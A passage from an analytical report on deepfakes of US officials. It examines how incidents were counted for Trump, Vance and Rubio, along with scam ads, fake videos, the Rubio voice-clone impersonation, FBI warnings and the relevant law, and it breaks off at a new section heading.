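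None of the 602 posts in Cybernews's study shows Levy Armstrong, so the count leaves out the fake image of her, the most deceptive one described here that Trump or the White House posted. The study's examples do include the picture of Trump as pope.

### Realistic or unrealistic, flattering or hostile

Researchers at Purdue University and the University of Zurich have a classification that helps to separate these cases. They ask whether a political deepfake is realistic, and whether it flatters or attacks the person it shows. Their sample of 70 fakes from the 2024 presidential election came from a Purdue collection that *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (2024) introduced. Tech Policy Press published the results:

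| | Flattering | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic | "Glowfakes", 10.1% | "Darkfakes", 11.6% |
| Unrealistic | "Fanfakes", 43.5% | "Foefakes", 34.8% |

Unrealistic fakes made up 78.3% of the sample. The percentages match group counts of 7, 8, 30 and 24, which total 69, so the researchers may have left one of the 70 fakes unclassified. With such small numbers, moving two or three fakes between groups would change the shares noticeably.

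"Realistic" here depends on the scene as well as the quality of the picture. A sharp, lifelike image of a candidate as an angel is still unrealistic, because viewers know that it never happened. The researchers put the White House's pictures of Trump as a Jedi and as Superman among the fanfakes. They didn't classify most of the posts described above, but their definitions suggest these places:

| Fake | Date | People shown | Likely type |
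|---|---|---|---|
| Trump as pope | 2 May 2025 | Trump | Fanfake |
| Obama's arrest | 20 July 2025 | Obama, Trump | Foefake of Obama, close to a darkfake |
| Medbeds | 27 September 2025 | Trump, Lara Trump | Glowfake |
| Fighter jet | 18 October 2025 | Trump, protesters | Fanfake of Trump, foefake of the protesters |
| "TRUMP 2028" | 28 November 2025 | Trump | Glowfake |
| Levy Armstrong crying | January 2026 | Levy Armstrong | Darkfake |
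| The Obamas as apes | 5 February 2026 | Barack and Michelle Obama | Foefake |
| Trump as a healer | 12 April 2026 | Trump | Fanfake |

The medbed video fits the classification least well. It shows Trump as a generous president in a believable news format, which makes it a glowfake, but it is most likely to harm sick people who might wait for a cure that doesn't exist. The classification is based on how a fake portrays the politician, so it doesn't account for harm to the audience.

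Six of the eight fakes show Trump, and none of the six attacks him. They are a selection of famous cases, so we can infer little from them about the rest of the 90 incidents counted for Trump. The percentages from 2024 don't tell us much about those incidents either. The six do show that a fake of Trump can attract worldwide coverage without doing him obvious harm.

### Can Trump be the target of his own post?

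Under Resemble AI's definition, Trump can be the target of a fake he posted himself, because the target is the person whose likeness the fake uses. That makes him the target of the picture of him as pope, though it may have no victim. But in ordinary English a target is someone under attack, and the company's chief executive, Ahmed, invited that reading by writing of "90 documented incidents targeting President Trump" while discussing a hostile fake.

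Trump chose to publish the Obama video, which amounts to consenting after the fact to the use of his likeness, so it would be odd to go on describing him as someone the video was used against. The TikTok user who made it presumably didn't ask his permission, and until Trump published it, the video was like any other unauthorized fake of him.

The Obama video is hard to classify because it shows both Trump and Obama. Both men are targets if the test is whose likeness the maker used, but only Obama is if the test is whom the video attacks or who did not consent, since Trump shared the video and Obama had no say. Cybernews could not count Obama, however, because he left office in 2017. Trump's attack on Obama therefore counts as one incident for Trump under the first test and is left out of the ranking under the other two.

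Counting every deepfake that shows a person's likeness, including Trump's own posts, is sensible for a ranking of whose face appears most often in newsworthy deepfakes. But most of the coverage presented the count as a ranking of who is under attack. Consent is a better test for that purpose because it excludes the pictures Trump chose to publish and keeps those that strangers made and spread without his consent, including flattering ones.

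### Striking out the self-posted fakes

If every self-posted fake were removed from Trump's 90 incidents, he would keep sole first place unless at least 77 of them (86%) were removed, because Rubio is second with 13. Trump's share of the total is more sensitive than his rank, because each removal lowers both his count and the total. If *k* incidents are removed and the other officials' counts stay the same, his share is (90 − *k*) / (156 − *k*).

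| Incidents struck out | Left for Trump | Left in total | Trump's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 156 | 58% |
| 24 | 66 | 132 | 50% |
| 45 | 45 | 111 | 41% |
| 60 | 30 | 96 | 31% |
| 76 | 14 | 80 | 18% |
| 77 | 13 | 79 | 16% |

Removing 24 of Trump's incidents would end his majority. If half of his incidents were self-posted, removing them would lower his share from 58% to 41% (45 of 111) and the Republican share of all incidents from 76% to 67%.

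No published breakdown shows how many of the 90 come from AI images that Trump or the White House posted. Moore cites Trump's fondness for posting such images as a reason his lead is unsurprising, but doesn't give a number.

The counts of these posts allow a rough guess at how many entries in the database they produced. PolitiFact found 36 on Trump's account and at least 14 on the White House's up to October 2025, and the Financial Times found 18 on his account from January to April 2026. Of these 68 or more posts, several don't show Trump, and some probably never became entries. But the counts miss the last ten weeks of 2025 and the whole 2024 campaign, the Financial Times describes its method as conservative, and a famous post could have produced more than one entry. Reaching 77 entries would still require Resemble AI to have recorded nearly every such post as a separate incident. Even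 half that number looks like a high estimate.

Self-posted fakes and duplicate entries could both be inflating Trump's total. If merging duplicates cut it to about 43, removing half of those incidents as self-posted would still leave 21 or 22, more than Rubio's 13.

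## Fakes of Trump and Vance made by other people

Other people were responsible for more than half of Trump's 90 incidents, even by a high estimate of how many came from his own posts. Some want money, some want to make him appear to say things he never said, and others just want to laugh at him.

### A $5,000 check from Trump

In April and May 2025, an advertiser calling itself Relief Eligibility Center ran a video on Facebook and Instagram in which Trump seemed to promise stimulus checks of "$5,000 per American." The footage came from his 2 April speech in the White House Rose Garden, and the frame around it imitated a post on X by Elon Musk, who was then leading Trump's cost-cutting drive. In *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project compares the video with a transcript of the speech, in which Trump made no such promise.

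The advertiser paid Meta, which owns both platforms, between $2,500 and $3,000 for the ad and aimed it at people over 65 in more than 20 states. Meta's records list an estimated audience of over a million, but that figure normally means the number of people who fit the advertiser's targeting criteria, not the number who watched. Meta requires political advertisers to disclose this kind of fakery, but the investigators found no disclosure. Meta eventually removed the ad. Nobody has documented how many people responded to it or what they lost.

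The group found 63 scam advertisers, which had paid Meta $49 million for more than 150,000 political ads. Many of the ads contained no deepfake. Some sold hats and tumblers, and others had a narrator talking over ordinary pictures of Trump.

The AI Incident Database counts the whole investigation as one incident, which also covers fakes of three other serving officials, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. If Resemble AI did the same, one of Trump's 90 incidents represents many ads. But two members of Congress, Dingell and Pfluger (2025), wrote to Meta about the episode two weeks later, and a news story about their letter could have been counted as a second incident.

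### From the ad to the payment

The video costs little to make, because the footage is public and voice cloning is cheap. The scammer then needs an account that can run political ads, for which Meta asks for official ID and a US mailing address. Losing an ad matters little when the scammer can run many copies. One advertiser ran 59 identical copies of an ad that promised seniors a spending card, and Meta removed more than three-quarters of them. The Tech Transparency Project cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta allowed advertisers between eight and 32 automated "strikes" for financial fraud before banning them.

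The ad only has to get people to click a link to a website with a deadline, such as enrollment that closes at midnight. Some sites ask for a name and an email address, which gives the scammer contact details for people who believed the ad. Those details are valuable even before anyone pays. On the spending card site, a chat agent named "Emily" told the investigators that they qualified no matter how they answered. It then gave them a phone number with a countdown timer, and their account of the scheme ends there.

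Other advertisers in the study offered a "free" tumbler, asked for card details to cover the shipping, and signed the buyer up for a membership that renewed every month. One 76-year-old wanted $443.84 back for 14 months of charges. Those ads didn't depend on deepfakes, but a scammer could collect money the same way after showing one.

A 38-year-old lawyer in Haveri, in the Indian state of Karnataka, lost money to a scam that used an AI-generated video of Trump, according to the police account in The Week's *Karnataka Lawyer duped by cyber fraudsters using AI-generated Trump video* (2025). In January 2025 he saw the video on YouTube, in which Trump appeared to promise high returns from "Donald Trump Hotel Rentals". A link took him to an app, where he entered his bank details and paid 1,500 rupees (about $17) to activate an account. The scheme promised 3% a day, a rate that would multiply a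 reinvested deposit more than 48,000 times in a year.

At first the scammers paid him. A 3% return on 1,500 rupees is 45 rupees (about 50 cents), so they spent very little to win his trust. By 4 April he had deposited 593,240 rupees (roughly $7,000). Then the payments stopped, and he couldn't withdraw his money. Police later froze 150,000 rupees in one of the accounts he had paid into.

The app displayed growing "earnings" for small tasks such as writing company profiles, according to Asian Hospitality, a trade publication that cites The Times of India. More than 200 people complained to police, claiming combined losses of nearly 20 million rupees (about $235,000).

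### BrokerChooser's two percentages

BrokerChooser, a company that compares online brokers, has put Trump first in two rankings that news sites present as evidence about fraud. His share of reports was 12.01% in the 2025 edition and 19.58% in the June 2026 edition. Each percentage matches a whole number of reports in a fairly small total, so the counts can be estimated.

| Person | 2025 edition | Likely count | June 2026 edition | Likely count |
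|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 12.01% | 49 | 19.58% | 84 |
| Elon Musk | 3.92% | 16 | 10.49% | 45 |
| Taylor Swift | 4.41% | 18 | 3.03% | 13 |
| All celebrity reports | 100% | 408 | 100% | 429 |

The 12.01% is Trump's share of reports about celebrity deepfakes, including some that had nothing to do with fraud. ITEdgeNews, a technology site, lists the actor James Earl Jones as tied with Swift at 4.41%, and adds that he had agreed to let AI recreate his voice as Darth Vader. That share would be 18 reports. Eighteen separate fakes of Jones seem unlikely, so BrokerChooser was probably counting news stories, many of them about the AI Darth Vader in the game Fortnite.

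The second percentage looks like the same kind of share. The published percentages fit a total of 429 too closely to be a coincidence, so 429 is probably the number of reports about celebrities. *Donald Trump tops list of most 'Deepfaked Celebrities'* (Batey, 2026) describes the percentage as a share of more than 4,000 fraud incidents, which would give Trump nearly 800, but the 4,000 is probably the whole collection. Cheat Sheet, an entertainment site, calls the percentage a share of "total deepfake reports". The site also quotes BrokerChooser's analyst, Ádám Nasli, as saying that "a significant chunk" of the celebrity deepfakes lead to fake investments, which implies that others don't.

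Swift's count seems to have fallen from 18 to 13 between the editions, which could not happen if BrokerChooser had only added a year of new reports to the old ones. It must have changed its records or its rules, so the increase from 12% to nearly 20% doesn't show that scammers turned to Trump.

### Trump on other countries' conflicts

In May 2025, shortly after India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire, a Facebook video appeared to show Trump accusing India of breaking it with a drone attack on civilians and asking, "India, do you really want to start a war?" Full Fact's *Video of Donald Trump talking about India and Pakistan is a deepfake* (2025) traced the footage to a White House news conference in September 2020. The video had over 344,000 views by then, its only documented effect.

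Dominic Lees, an expert on generative AI at the University of Reading, told Full Fact that the maker had cloned Trump's voice and redrawn the lower part of his face to match. The lips were blurred and the rhythm of the speech was wrong. Lees said almost every deepfake of this sort has background music to hide the poor quality of the cloned voice.

Similar clips appeared in March 2026, after the US and Israel attacked Iran. In one, which gained tens of thousands of views, Trump seemed to say that Pakistan had warned both countries and had its forces on alert. Geo News' *Video claiming to show Trump warning Pakistan over US-Iran tensions* debunked it. In another, he seemed to tell Pakistan to stay out of the conflict and fix its economy. Geo News' *Did Trump caution Pakistan against backing Saudi Arabia?* (2026) found that the footage came from a December 2025 speech in which he didn't mention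 Pakistan.

The AI Incident Database also lists fakes in which Trump backs the secession of Biafra from Nigeria, endorses the Nigerian politician Peter Obi and criticizes a former deputy president of Kenya. People in most countries care what a US president thinks of their disputes, so forgers abroad have a reason to fake his voice. Some of the 90 incidents may therefore have had little to do with American politics.

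### A video at the housing department

On the morning of 24 February 2025, screens at the headquarters of the US housing department showed an AI video of Trump rubbing and kissing Musk's feet, under the words "Long live the real king". The caption mocked a post from the week before in which Trump wrote "Long Live the King!", according to The Hill's *AI video of Trump kissing Musk's feet plays on TVs*. Musk had just ordered federal employees to email a list of what they had done that week.

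An agency source quoted in 404 Media's *AI Video of Trump Sucking Musk's Toes Blasted on Government Office TVs* said the video looped for about five minutes. Staff had to switch off each television by hand. A spokesperson promised "appropriate action" against everyone involved, but it was unclear who was responsible, according to Axios' *Fake video of Trump kissing Musk's feet appears at HUD building* (2025).

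This fake was obvious without a fact-checker, and the known harm was a few minutes of disruption and some embarrassment over who controlled the screens. In a count of incidents, it has the same weight as the Karnataka fraud.

Some fakes that mock Trump also look real. In December 2025 a picture of him leaning on a walker spread widely, and a political strategist shared it. Fact-checkers identified it as AI-generated partly by SynthID, an invisible mark that Google's AI tools add to their pictures. According to the AI Incident Database, the picture caused public confusion, as did the later video of him outside Walter Reed.

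### The recording of Vance on Musk

On 23 March 2025, TikTok users posted a muffled, supposedly leaked recording in which Vance seemed to complain about Musk. The voice says Musk is "making us look bad", is "not even an American", and has "the audacity to act like he is an elected official." One copy had 1.9 million views by the next day, when it disappeared from TikTok, and another had 1.4 million on X, according to NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites.

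The recording of J.D. Vance criticizing Elon Musk is almost certainly fake, though nobody has admitted making it. Schenk (2025), in *Leaked J.D. Vance Audio With Musk Criticism Is AI*, ran the audio through a detector, which scored its authenticity at 9 out of 100, and noticed that the caption misspelled the vice president's name as "Vence". Abels (2025), in *Why you should be skeptical of that 'leaked' audio of JD Vance*, points out that none of the people posting it said where, when or how it was recorded.

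Abels also consulted V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, who isolated the voice and tried 20 detection programs. All 20 rated the recording more likely fake than real, but only seven gave a higher probability. Subrahmanian called it likely fabricated and "possibly" made with AI. In 404 Media's *Viral Audio of JD Vance Badmouthing Elon Musk Is Fake*, the detection company Reality Defender said that someone had probably added the noise and echo to hide flaws in the voice.

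Vance and his communications director called the clip fake. Their denials are weak evidence, since they would have had good reason to deny a genuine leak too. The missing source and the agreement among the detectors are better evidence that it was fake.

The fake was believable because it exaggerated criticism Vance had really made. Nine days earlier, he had told NBC News that Musk had made "mistakes", according to FactCheck.org's *Viral Posts Share Phony 'Leaked' Audio of Vance Criticizing Musk*. The liberal site Daily Kos acknowledged that nobody had verified the recording but decided to treat the voice as Vance's "until demonstrated otherwise".

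### What else may be among Vance's 12

Neither the press accounts of the Cybernews study nor Resemble AI's public pages list Vance's 12 incidents. The recording is the most likely to be among them, because at least five outlets covered it and NewsGuard tested it with Resemble AI's detector. Other candidates have to come from fact-checkers' reports.

| Fake | Date | What the maker faked | Likely to count for Vance? |
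|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint about Musk | March 2025 | Vance's voice | Very likely |
| Reply to jokes about the pope's death | April 2025 | Vance's voice | Likely |
| Explanation of the tilted coffin | September 2025 | Vance's voice | Likely |
| Argument in a restaurant | December 2025 | Pictures of Vance and his wife | Likely |
| Question about his suit in Greenland | Spring 2025 | A reporter's question | Doubtful |
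| Usha Vance regretting her marriage | May 2025 | Usha Vance's words | Unlikely |
| News report about his plane | April 2026 | A news anchor's voice | Unlikely |
| Bald and chubby portraits | 2024 onward | The shape of his face | Unlikely |

Two of the likely fakes added new audio to old video. Vance met Pope Francis on Easter Sunday 2025, the day before Francis died, and jokes about the timing followed. In a clip on X, Vance seemed to respond to them by saying how sincerely he had wished the pope well. Lead Stories (2025) matched the footage to his speech at the Republican convention in July 2024.

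The coffin video appeared on TikTok three days after the conservative activist Charlie Kirk was killed. In it, Vance seems to explain that he had Kirk's coffin tilted 30 degrees to protect the body. Schenk (2025), in *Fake Clip Shows JD Vance Explaining 'Thirty Degree Tilt'*, found the same outfit and background in a CNN interview from October 2024. The speech makes Vance sound loyal and grief-stricken. The account that posted it was named "celebrity.time2", so its owner may have wanted views rather than to damage Vance.

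The restaurant picture, which appears to show Vance in a white T-shirt arguing with his wife, Usha, shows that detectors can be badly wrong. One program put the probability of AI use at 97%, another rated AI use unlikely, and a specialist at Drexel University found no traces of it. The YouTuber Keith Edwards then confirmed to Snopes, for *Does an image show JD Vance arguing with his wife* (2025), that he had made the picture with ChatGPT as a video thumbnail, but it had started to circulate without that context. The White House later complained that a Daily Mail article about the picture didn't make clear that it was fake.

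Whether the doubtful cases count depends on whose likeness the maker used. In the Greenland video, which Daily Dot debunked, a voice asks Vance why he isn't wearing a suit, but he says nothing false himself. *US Vice President JD Vance's wife targeted in AI deepfake video* (Atkinson, 2025) describes a fake of Usha Vance, who holds none of the 602 posts. *India Today Report On JD Vance's Plane Not Landing In Pak* (Alphonso, 2026) describes a fake of a news anchor whose voice someone cloned. If Cybernews searched for officials' names, though, it could have included all three in Vance's total.

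The comic portraits are by far the best known altered pictures of Vance. People used ordinary photo editing or FaceApp, a phone app that alters faces, to give him fat cheeks, a baby's bald head or long curls. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that a mural of the bald version outside a restaurant in the city drew visitors from other states. On Halloween 2025 Vance dressed as the curly-haired version and posted a picture that got over 51 million views in three days, according to Know Your Meme's *J.D. Vance Edited Face Photoshops*.

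These portraits distort his face but don't show him doing or saying anything, and nobody could mistake them for photographs. So most of them are not deepfakes in the sense used here, even when the app used AI.

That leaves four good candidates, so at least eight of the 12 are unaccounted for. Some may come from the 2024 campaign, and others may be repeat entries for the Musk recording. The restaurant picture is the only fake of Vance on the AI Incident Database's *JD Vance* page, which doesn't include the recording.

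### Why forgers choose famous people

Five of the fakes described above reuse genuine footage. A famous politician has spoken in so many settings that a forger can find a suitable background for almost any subject. But there are plenty of recordings of ordinary members of Congress too, so the supply of footage better explains why politicians are easy to fake than why Trump is so far ahead of the rest.

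Recognition matters more, especially for ads and jokes. Nasli told Cheat Sheet that people scrolling through Facebook give an ad a second or two and tend to respond to a familiar face before they question it. Plenty of Americans don't trust Trump, and scammers seem to allow for this. One advertiser in the Tech Transparency Project's study promoted the same "relief check" with a fake of Karoline Leavitt, Trump's press secretary, and a fake of Sanders, one of Trump's fiercest critics.

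Presidents differ most from ordinary representatives in what people will believe they said. Trump and Musk really had talked about sending Americans $5,000 from the savings of the cost-cutting drive. A new member of Congress can't send everyone a check or threaten another country with war, so few people would believe a fake that showed one doing either.

Fact-checkers and editors are also drawn to famous people, so a count based on news stories would put Trump first even if forgers had no preference. The Tech Transparency Project's study is a partial check on this, because its investigators started from Meta's records of ad spending, not press coverage. They still found fakes of Trump, Musk, Sanders, Warren and Ocasio-Cortez, so scammers seem to prefer famous faces. But the group didn't count the ads by face and may have picked the best-known people as its examples, so the study doesn't show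 how large Trump's lead would be without the effect of press coverage.

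## The cloned voice of Marco Rubio

Whoever cloned Marco Rubio's voice in June 2025 was trying to reach a few powerful people, unlike most of the people who faked Trump and Vance, who wanted a big audience. The public found out only because a diplomatic cable reached the press.

### A Signal account in Rubio's name

In mid-June an unknown person opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the name "marco.rubio@state.gov". The name looks like a State Department email address, but it isn't Rubio's real one, and Signal users can choose any display name. The impostor contacted at least five people outside the department: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails on Signal for at least two people and sent one a text message inviting them to talk on Signal.

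The State Department described all this in a cable to its embassies and consulates on 3 July. The Washington Post obtained the cable and broke the story in *Marco Rubio Impersonated with Voice AI reached senior government officials* (2025), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. According to the cable, the impostor was probably after "access to information or accounts". Officials wouldn't tell the Post who the five people were or what the messages contained.

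The news reports describe one of the five differently. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) story, lists "a U.S. senator", while the cable, as quoted in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, lists "a U.S. member of Congress". Both can be right, since senators are members of Congress. The AP also spoke to two officials, who may have been more specific than the cable.

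A Signal message from Rubio would have looked normal in 2025. In March, a journalist had been added to a Signal group where Rubio, Vance and other senior officials were discussing plans to attack Houthi forces in Yemen, so it was widely known that they used the app.

The voice was easy to make too. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Washington Post that 15 to 20 seconds of audio is enough, and that the user only has to click a button claiming permission to use the voice. Farid considered voicemail especially effective because it isn't interactive. The recipient can't ask questions, so the impostor doesn't have to improvise answers in Rubio's voice.

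### "Not very sophisticated" or "perfectly mimicked"

One of the two officials who spoke to the AP said the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated". The other said the department still thought it "prudent" to warn its staff and foreign governments. The Post could not find out whether any of the five had replied.

Resemble AI gave a more alarming account in its report on the third quarter of 2025, writing that the messages "perfectly mimicked" Rubio's voice and writing style and that the impostor "successfully reached" at least five high-profile targets. The company offers no evidence for "perfectly", and outsiders can't test the claim because no recording of the voicemails seems to be public. "Successfully reached" may also overstate what happened, since the impostor may have only left messages.

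Resemble AI's detection tools would be worth more if fakes were flawless, while the State Department would not want to admit that someone posing as Rubio had fooled a foreign minister. The official may also have meant that the scheme as a whole was crude, even if the voice clone was good. The clone's quality therefore remains unknown. The official is the better source on whether the impersonation worked, because the official had access to the department's findings and nobody has publicly identified any information or account that the impostor obtained.

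The cable reported "no direct cyber threat" to the department itself, but warned that any information the department had shared with the people contacted could leak if the impostor got into their accounts.

### The search for the impostor

US authorities didn't know who was responsible in July 2025, and they don't seem to have named or charged anyone since. In August 2026, the AI Incident Database's entry *Purported AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate Secretary of State Marco Rubio* still listed those responsible as "unknown actors".

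One of the news stories in that entry is from Cybernews itself, which wrote in the headline that Russian actors were suspected. This was probably a mix-up. According to Hansler's CNN story, *Someone using AI to impersonate Marco Rubio contacted at least five people*, the cable described "two distinct campaigns" and linked Russia only to the other campaign, not to the Rubio impersonation. CBS News calls the Russia-linked campaign "separate and unrelated".

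In the Russian campaign, which began in April 2025, hackers posed as a fictitious State Department official and invited scholars, activists, journalists and former officials to a meeting. The hackers wanted them to link an outside application to their personal Gmail accounts, which would have let the hackers keep reading their email. The hackers used four apparently fake addresses at the department's real domain to make their correspondence with one British expert on Russia look official. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab believe the hackers knew that the department's mail server accepts messages to addresses that don't exist, so no error message would reveal that the addresses were fake.

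This campaign took far more skill and patience than leaving a voicemail in a cloned voice. But it didn't impersonate a real official or use any known deepfake, so Cybernews would have had no reason to count it.

In March 2026 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts*, a warning about attempts to break into the messaging accounts of officials, military personnel and journalists. Russian spies want the sort of access that the Rubio impostor wanted, but so do ordinary criminals, so the warning doesn't help much in identifying the impostor.

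### The FBI's two warnings

In May 2025, a month before the Rubio account appeared, the FBI warned that since April "malicious actors" had been posing as senior US officials in texts and AI-generated voice messages. Many of the people they contacted were current or former officials.

In December the FBI moved the start of the activity back by more than a year. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) dates it to "at least 2023" and says that impostors had posed as White House staff, Cabinet-level officials, members of Congress and senior state officials, and had also written to officials' relatives and friends. The FBI doesn't explain the new date, but investigators may have connected older cases to the newer ones. It also doesn't say whether one group or several were responsible. The State Department's cable said only that the Rubio messages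 resembled earlier activity the FBI had investigated.

The FBI says the impostor usually starts with an ordinary text message about a subject the recipient knows well, then almost immediately asks to continue on an encrypted app such as Signal, Telegram or WhatsApp. The text message in the Rubio case, which invited the recipient to talk on Signal, fits this first step.

On the new app, the impostor builds trust by discussing trade or security policy, offering to arrange a meeting with the president, or saying that the recipient is being considered for a company's board. The impostor then asks for a copy of a passport, a transfer of money abroad or an introduction to somebody else.

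Impostors also ask for an authentication code, the short number a service sends to verify a login. According to the FBI, the code lets them sync their own device with the recipient's contact list. They then have the names and numbers of the next people to approach, and know whom those people trust. In the version the FBI described in May, the invitation to change apps contained a malicious link.

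The FBI's main advice is to find a phone number for the official independently and call it before replying. It also tells people never to give anyone an authentication code, and to agree on a secret word with their families. The rest is about spotting fakes, for example by listening to tone and word choice, but the FBI concedes that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. Calling back is safer because it works however good the clone is.

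The impersonations continued in 2026. In July the FBI warned of scammers who posed as its staff and used AI-generated videos to cheat people who had already lost money to fraud. Before the midterm elections it also warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices to steal money and voters' data (Markovic, 2026, *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*).

### The calls from "Susie Wiles"

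Before the Rubio case, someone impersonated Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, in calls and texts to senators, governors and business executives in the spring of 2025. The Wall Street Journal revealed this in May, and the White House confirmed an investigation the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. The messages didn't come from her number, but the impostor seemed to have the contacts from her personal phone, and it was unclear how the impostor got them.

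Some people at first thought the texts were official requests. The impostor asked one legislator for a list of people Trump could pardon, according to Fox News' *FBI investigating efforts to impersonate WH Chief of Staff Susie Wiles*. Others became suspicious when the impostor asked questions about the president that Wiles could presumably have answered herself.

Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, took one of the calls from the person impersonating Wiles. "It took me a second to realize it wasn't her," he said in the Washington Examiner's *Marco Rubio deepfake scam underscores the 'explosion' of AI voice impersonation*. Scott then told Wiles. His account suggests that the voice could briefly fool even someone who could reach her directly. Trump told reporters that nobody could impersonate her because "there's only one Susie." The Journal said only that AI may have generated the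 voice, so the case may not have been a deepfake.

### Rubio and Starlink

An earlier fake of Rubio was posted publicly on X. On 4 March 2025, an account asking for donations, supposedly for Ukraine, shared a video in which he appeared to threaten to cut off the Ukrainian army's internet access. Ukraine's troops rely on Starlink, the satellite network run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX. The US had just suspended military aid after Trump and President Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in the Oval Office, so the threat seemed possible.

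AFP traced the footage in *Fake Marco Rubio audio on Starlink, Ukraine spreads online* (2025), a fact-check that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The video opens with a genuine CNN interview from 28 February, in which Rubio says Zelensky should apologize for turning the meeting into a "fiasco". It then cuts to pictures of the quarrel while a voice like Rubio's says he will see Musk within days and "convince him to cut off the Ukrainian Army from Starlink."

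Because of the cut, the forger didn't have to match Rubio's lips to the new words. But Siwei Lyu, a media forensics researcher at the University at Buffalo, noticed that the background noise and echo of Rubio's microphone disappeared at the cut. Lyu's detection software rated the audio "very likely AI-generated". CNN said the clip had never aired, and the State Department's transcript of the interview doesn't mention Starlink.

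The video spread in several languages, including French and Polish. On 9 March, in an online argument with Poland's foreign minister, Rubio wrote that nobody had threatened to cut Ukraine off. Unlike the voicemails, this fake could influence many people, at a time when Ukrainians had good reason to worry about American support.

### Impersonation was already a crime

Section 912 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to pretend to be a US officer or employee and either act in that role or use it to demand or obtain money, a document or anything else of value. The offence carries up to three years in prison. An impostor who cheats people out of money through calls or messages can also be charged with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in most cases. Neither offence depends on how the impostor produces the voice.

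In a recent case that didn't involve an official, prosecutors used laws older than voice cloning against a man who impersonated someone with AI. A federal judge in Florida sentenced him in November 2026 to 47 months in prison for posing as a popular streamer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months in Prison* (2026). He had sent the organizers of a cryptocurrency project an AI-generated voice recording to confirm that the streamer would promote the project, and they paid him about $260,000. He pleaded guilty to money laundering and aggravated identity theft, as Newsroom America's *Port St. Lucie Man Sentenced to 47 Months for AI Voice Impersonation* (2026) reports.

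The Rubio impostor isn't known to have asked for money, so section 912 looks like a better fit than wire fraud, which requires a scheme to get money or property. But section 912 covers only the impersonation of federal officials, and the FBI says impostors also pose as state officials. The section probably doesn't cover the Starlink video either, because its maker showed Rubio saying something false but didn't pose as him when dealing with anyone.

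Federal regulators also declared AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal in 2024, after calls using a fake Joe Biden voice told thousands of New Hampshire voters to skip the state's primary. The Washington Examiner notes that the rule applies mainly to mass calls, so it does little about a single message on Signal.

In November 2025 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Neal Dunn, a Republican, introduced the *AI Fraud Deterrence Act* (2025), which cites the Wiles and Rubio cases as reasons to act. The bill would add the words "including with the use of artificial intelligence" to section 912 and allow fines of up to $1 million when an impostor uses AI. The maximum prison term for impersonation would remain three years, and satire would be exempt if it clearly disclosed that it wasn't authentic. The headline of a news story on Lieu's website, *AI fraud bill seeks to criminalize deepfakes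 of federal officials* (2025), overstates these changes.

Congress had not acted on the bill by May 2026, when the tracker PolicyRisk still listed it as "Introduced". The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027.

### Counting private messages

Rubio's impostor contacted at least five people, and the AI Incident Database treats the whole episode as one incident with 23 reports. Some of the reports add little about Rubio, including a local television story about AI enthusiasts in Cincinnati, an essay about a scam call to the writer's father, and a law firm's article on extortion. The database's entry for the Starlink video, which spread across several countries, has only one report, so counting reports would make the voicemails seem 23 times as important as the video.

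The OECD's monitor has two entries that cover the voicemails. *AI Voice Cloning Used to Impersonate U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025) covers only that episode, while the other entry also includes unrelated articles. Dates don't reliably reveal such duplicates. The AI Incident Database dates the episode to 15 June, Lieu and Dunn's bill dates it to "July 2025", and Resemble AI dates it to 9 July, after the press had reported it. Duplicates like these could explain some of Rubio's ten entries in Resemble AI's data for that quarter.

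Private fakes that never reach the press have the opposite effect. Fact-checkers can find a public video themselves, but a voicemail to a foreign minister becomes news only if someone talks about it. Recipients have reasons to keep quiet, particularly if they replied. Scott told the Examiner about his call only after the Rubio story broke, a few months after the call took place.

The FBI says impostors have posed as Cabinet-level officials and members of Congress since 2023, a period that includes both years of the Cybernews count. But neither of its 2025 warnings names the officials impersonated, so a ranking of named officials can't include these cases. Wiles, whose case did become public, apparently isn't one of the 602 officials in the study.

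Complaints to the FBI about government impersonation rose from 17,300 in 2024 to 32,500 in 2025, according to FEDagent's *Cyber Scams Impersonating U.S. Officials Nearly Double in 2025*. Most of these probably involved neither AI nor a famous official. But if one in a thousand used a cloned voice of someone in the Cybernews study, that would be about 50 cases in two years, compared with the study's total of 156 deepfakes of all kinds.

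Rubio's 13 incidents may therefore overstate the number of separate episodes that reached the news and still understate how often impostors have used his voice. The private cases missing from the count may also involve a different mix of officials. A private text asking for something is easier to believe from a Cabinet secretary or a chief of staff than from the president. The impostors in the FBI's December warning offered people a meeting with the president, and the FBI doesn't mention any who pretended to be him. If all the private fakes were known, Trump's lead would probably be smaller.

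## Fake videos of Ocasio-Cortez, Klobuchar and Jeffries

The best-known fakes of Democrats were public from the start, unlike the voicemails in Rubio's name. The three Democrats with the most incidents in the Cybernews count are Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Senator Amy Klobuchar and House minority leader Hakeem Jeffries. Each appeared in a crude fake video in 2025, and two of the videos were about the same jeans advert.

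### Ocasio-Cortez on the House floor

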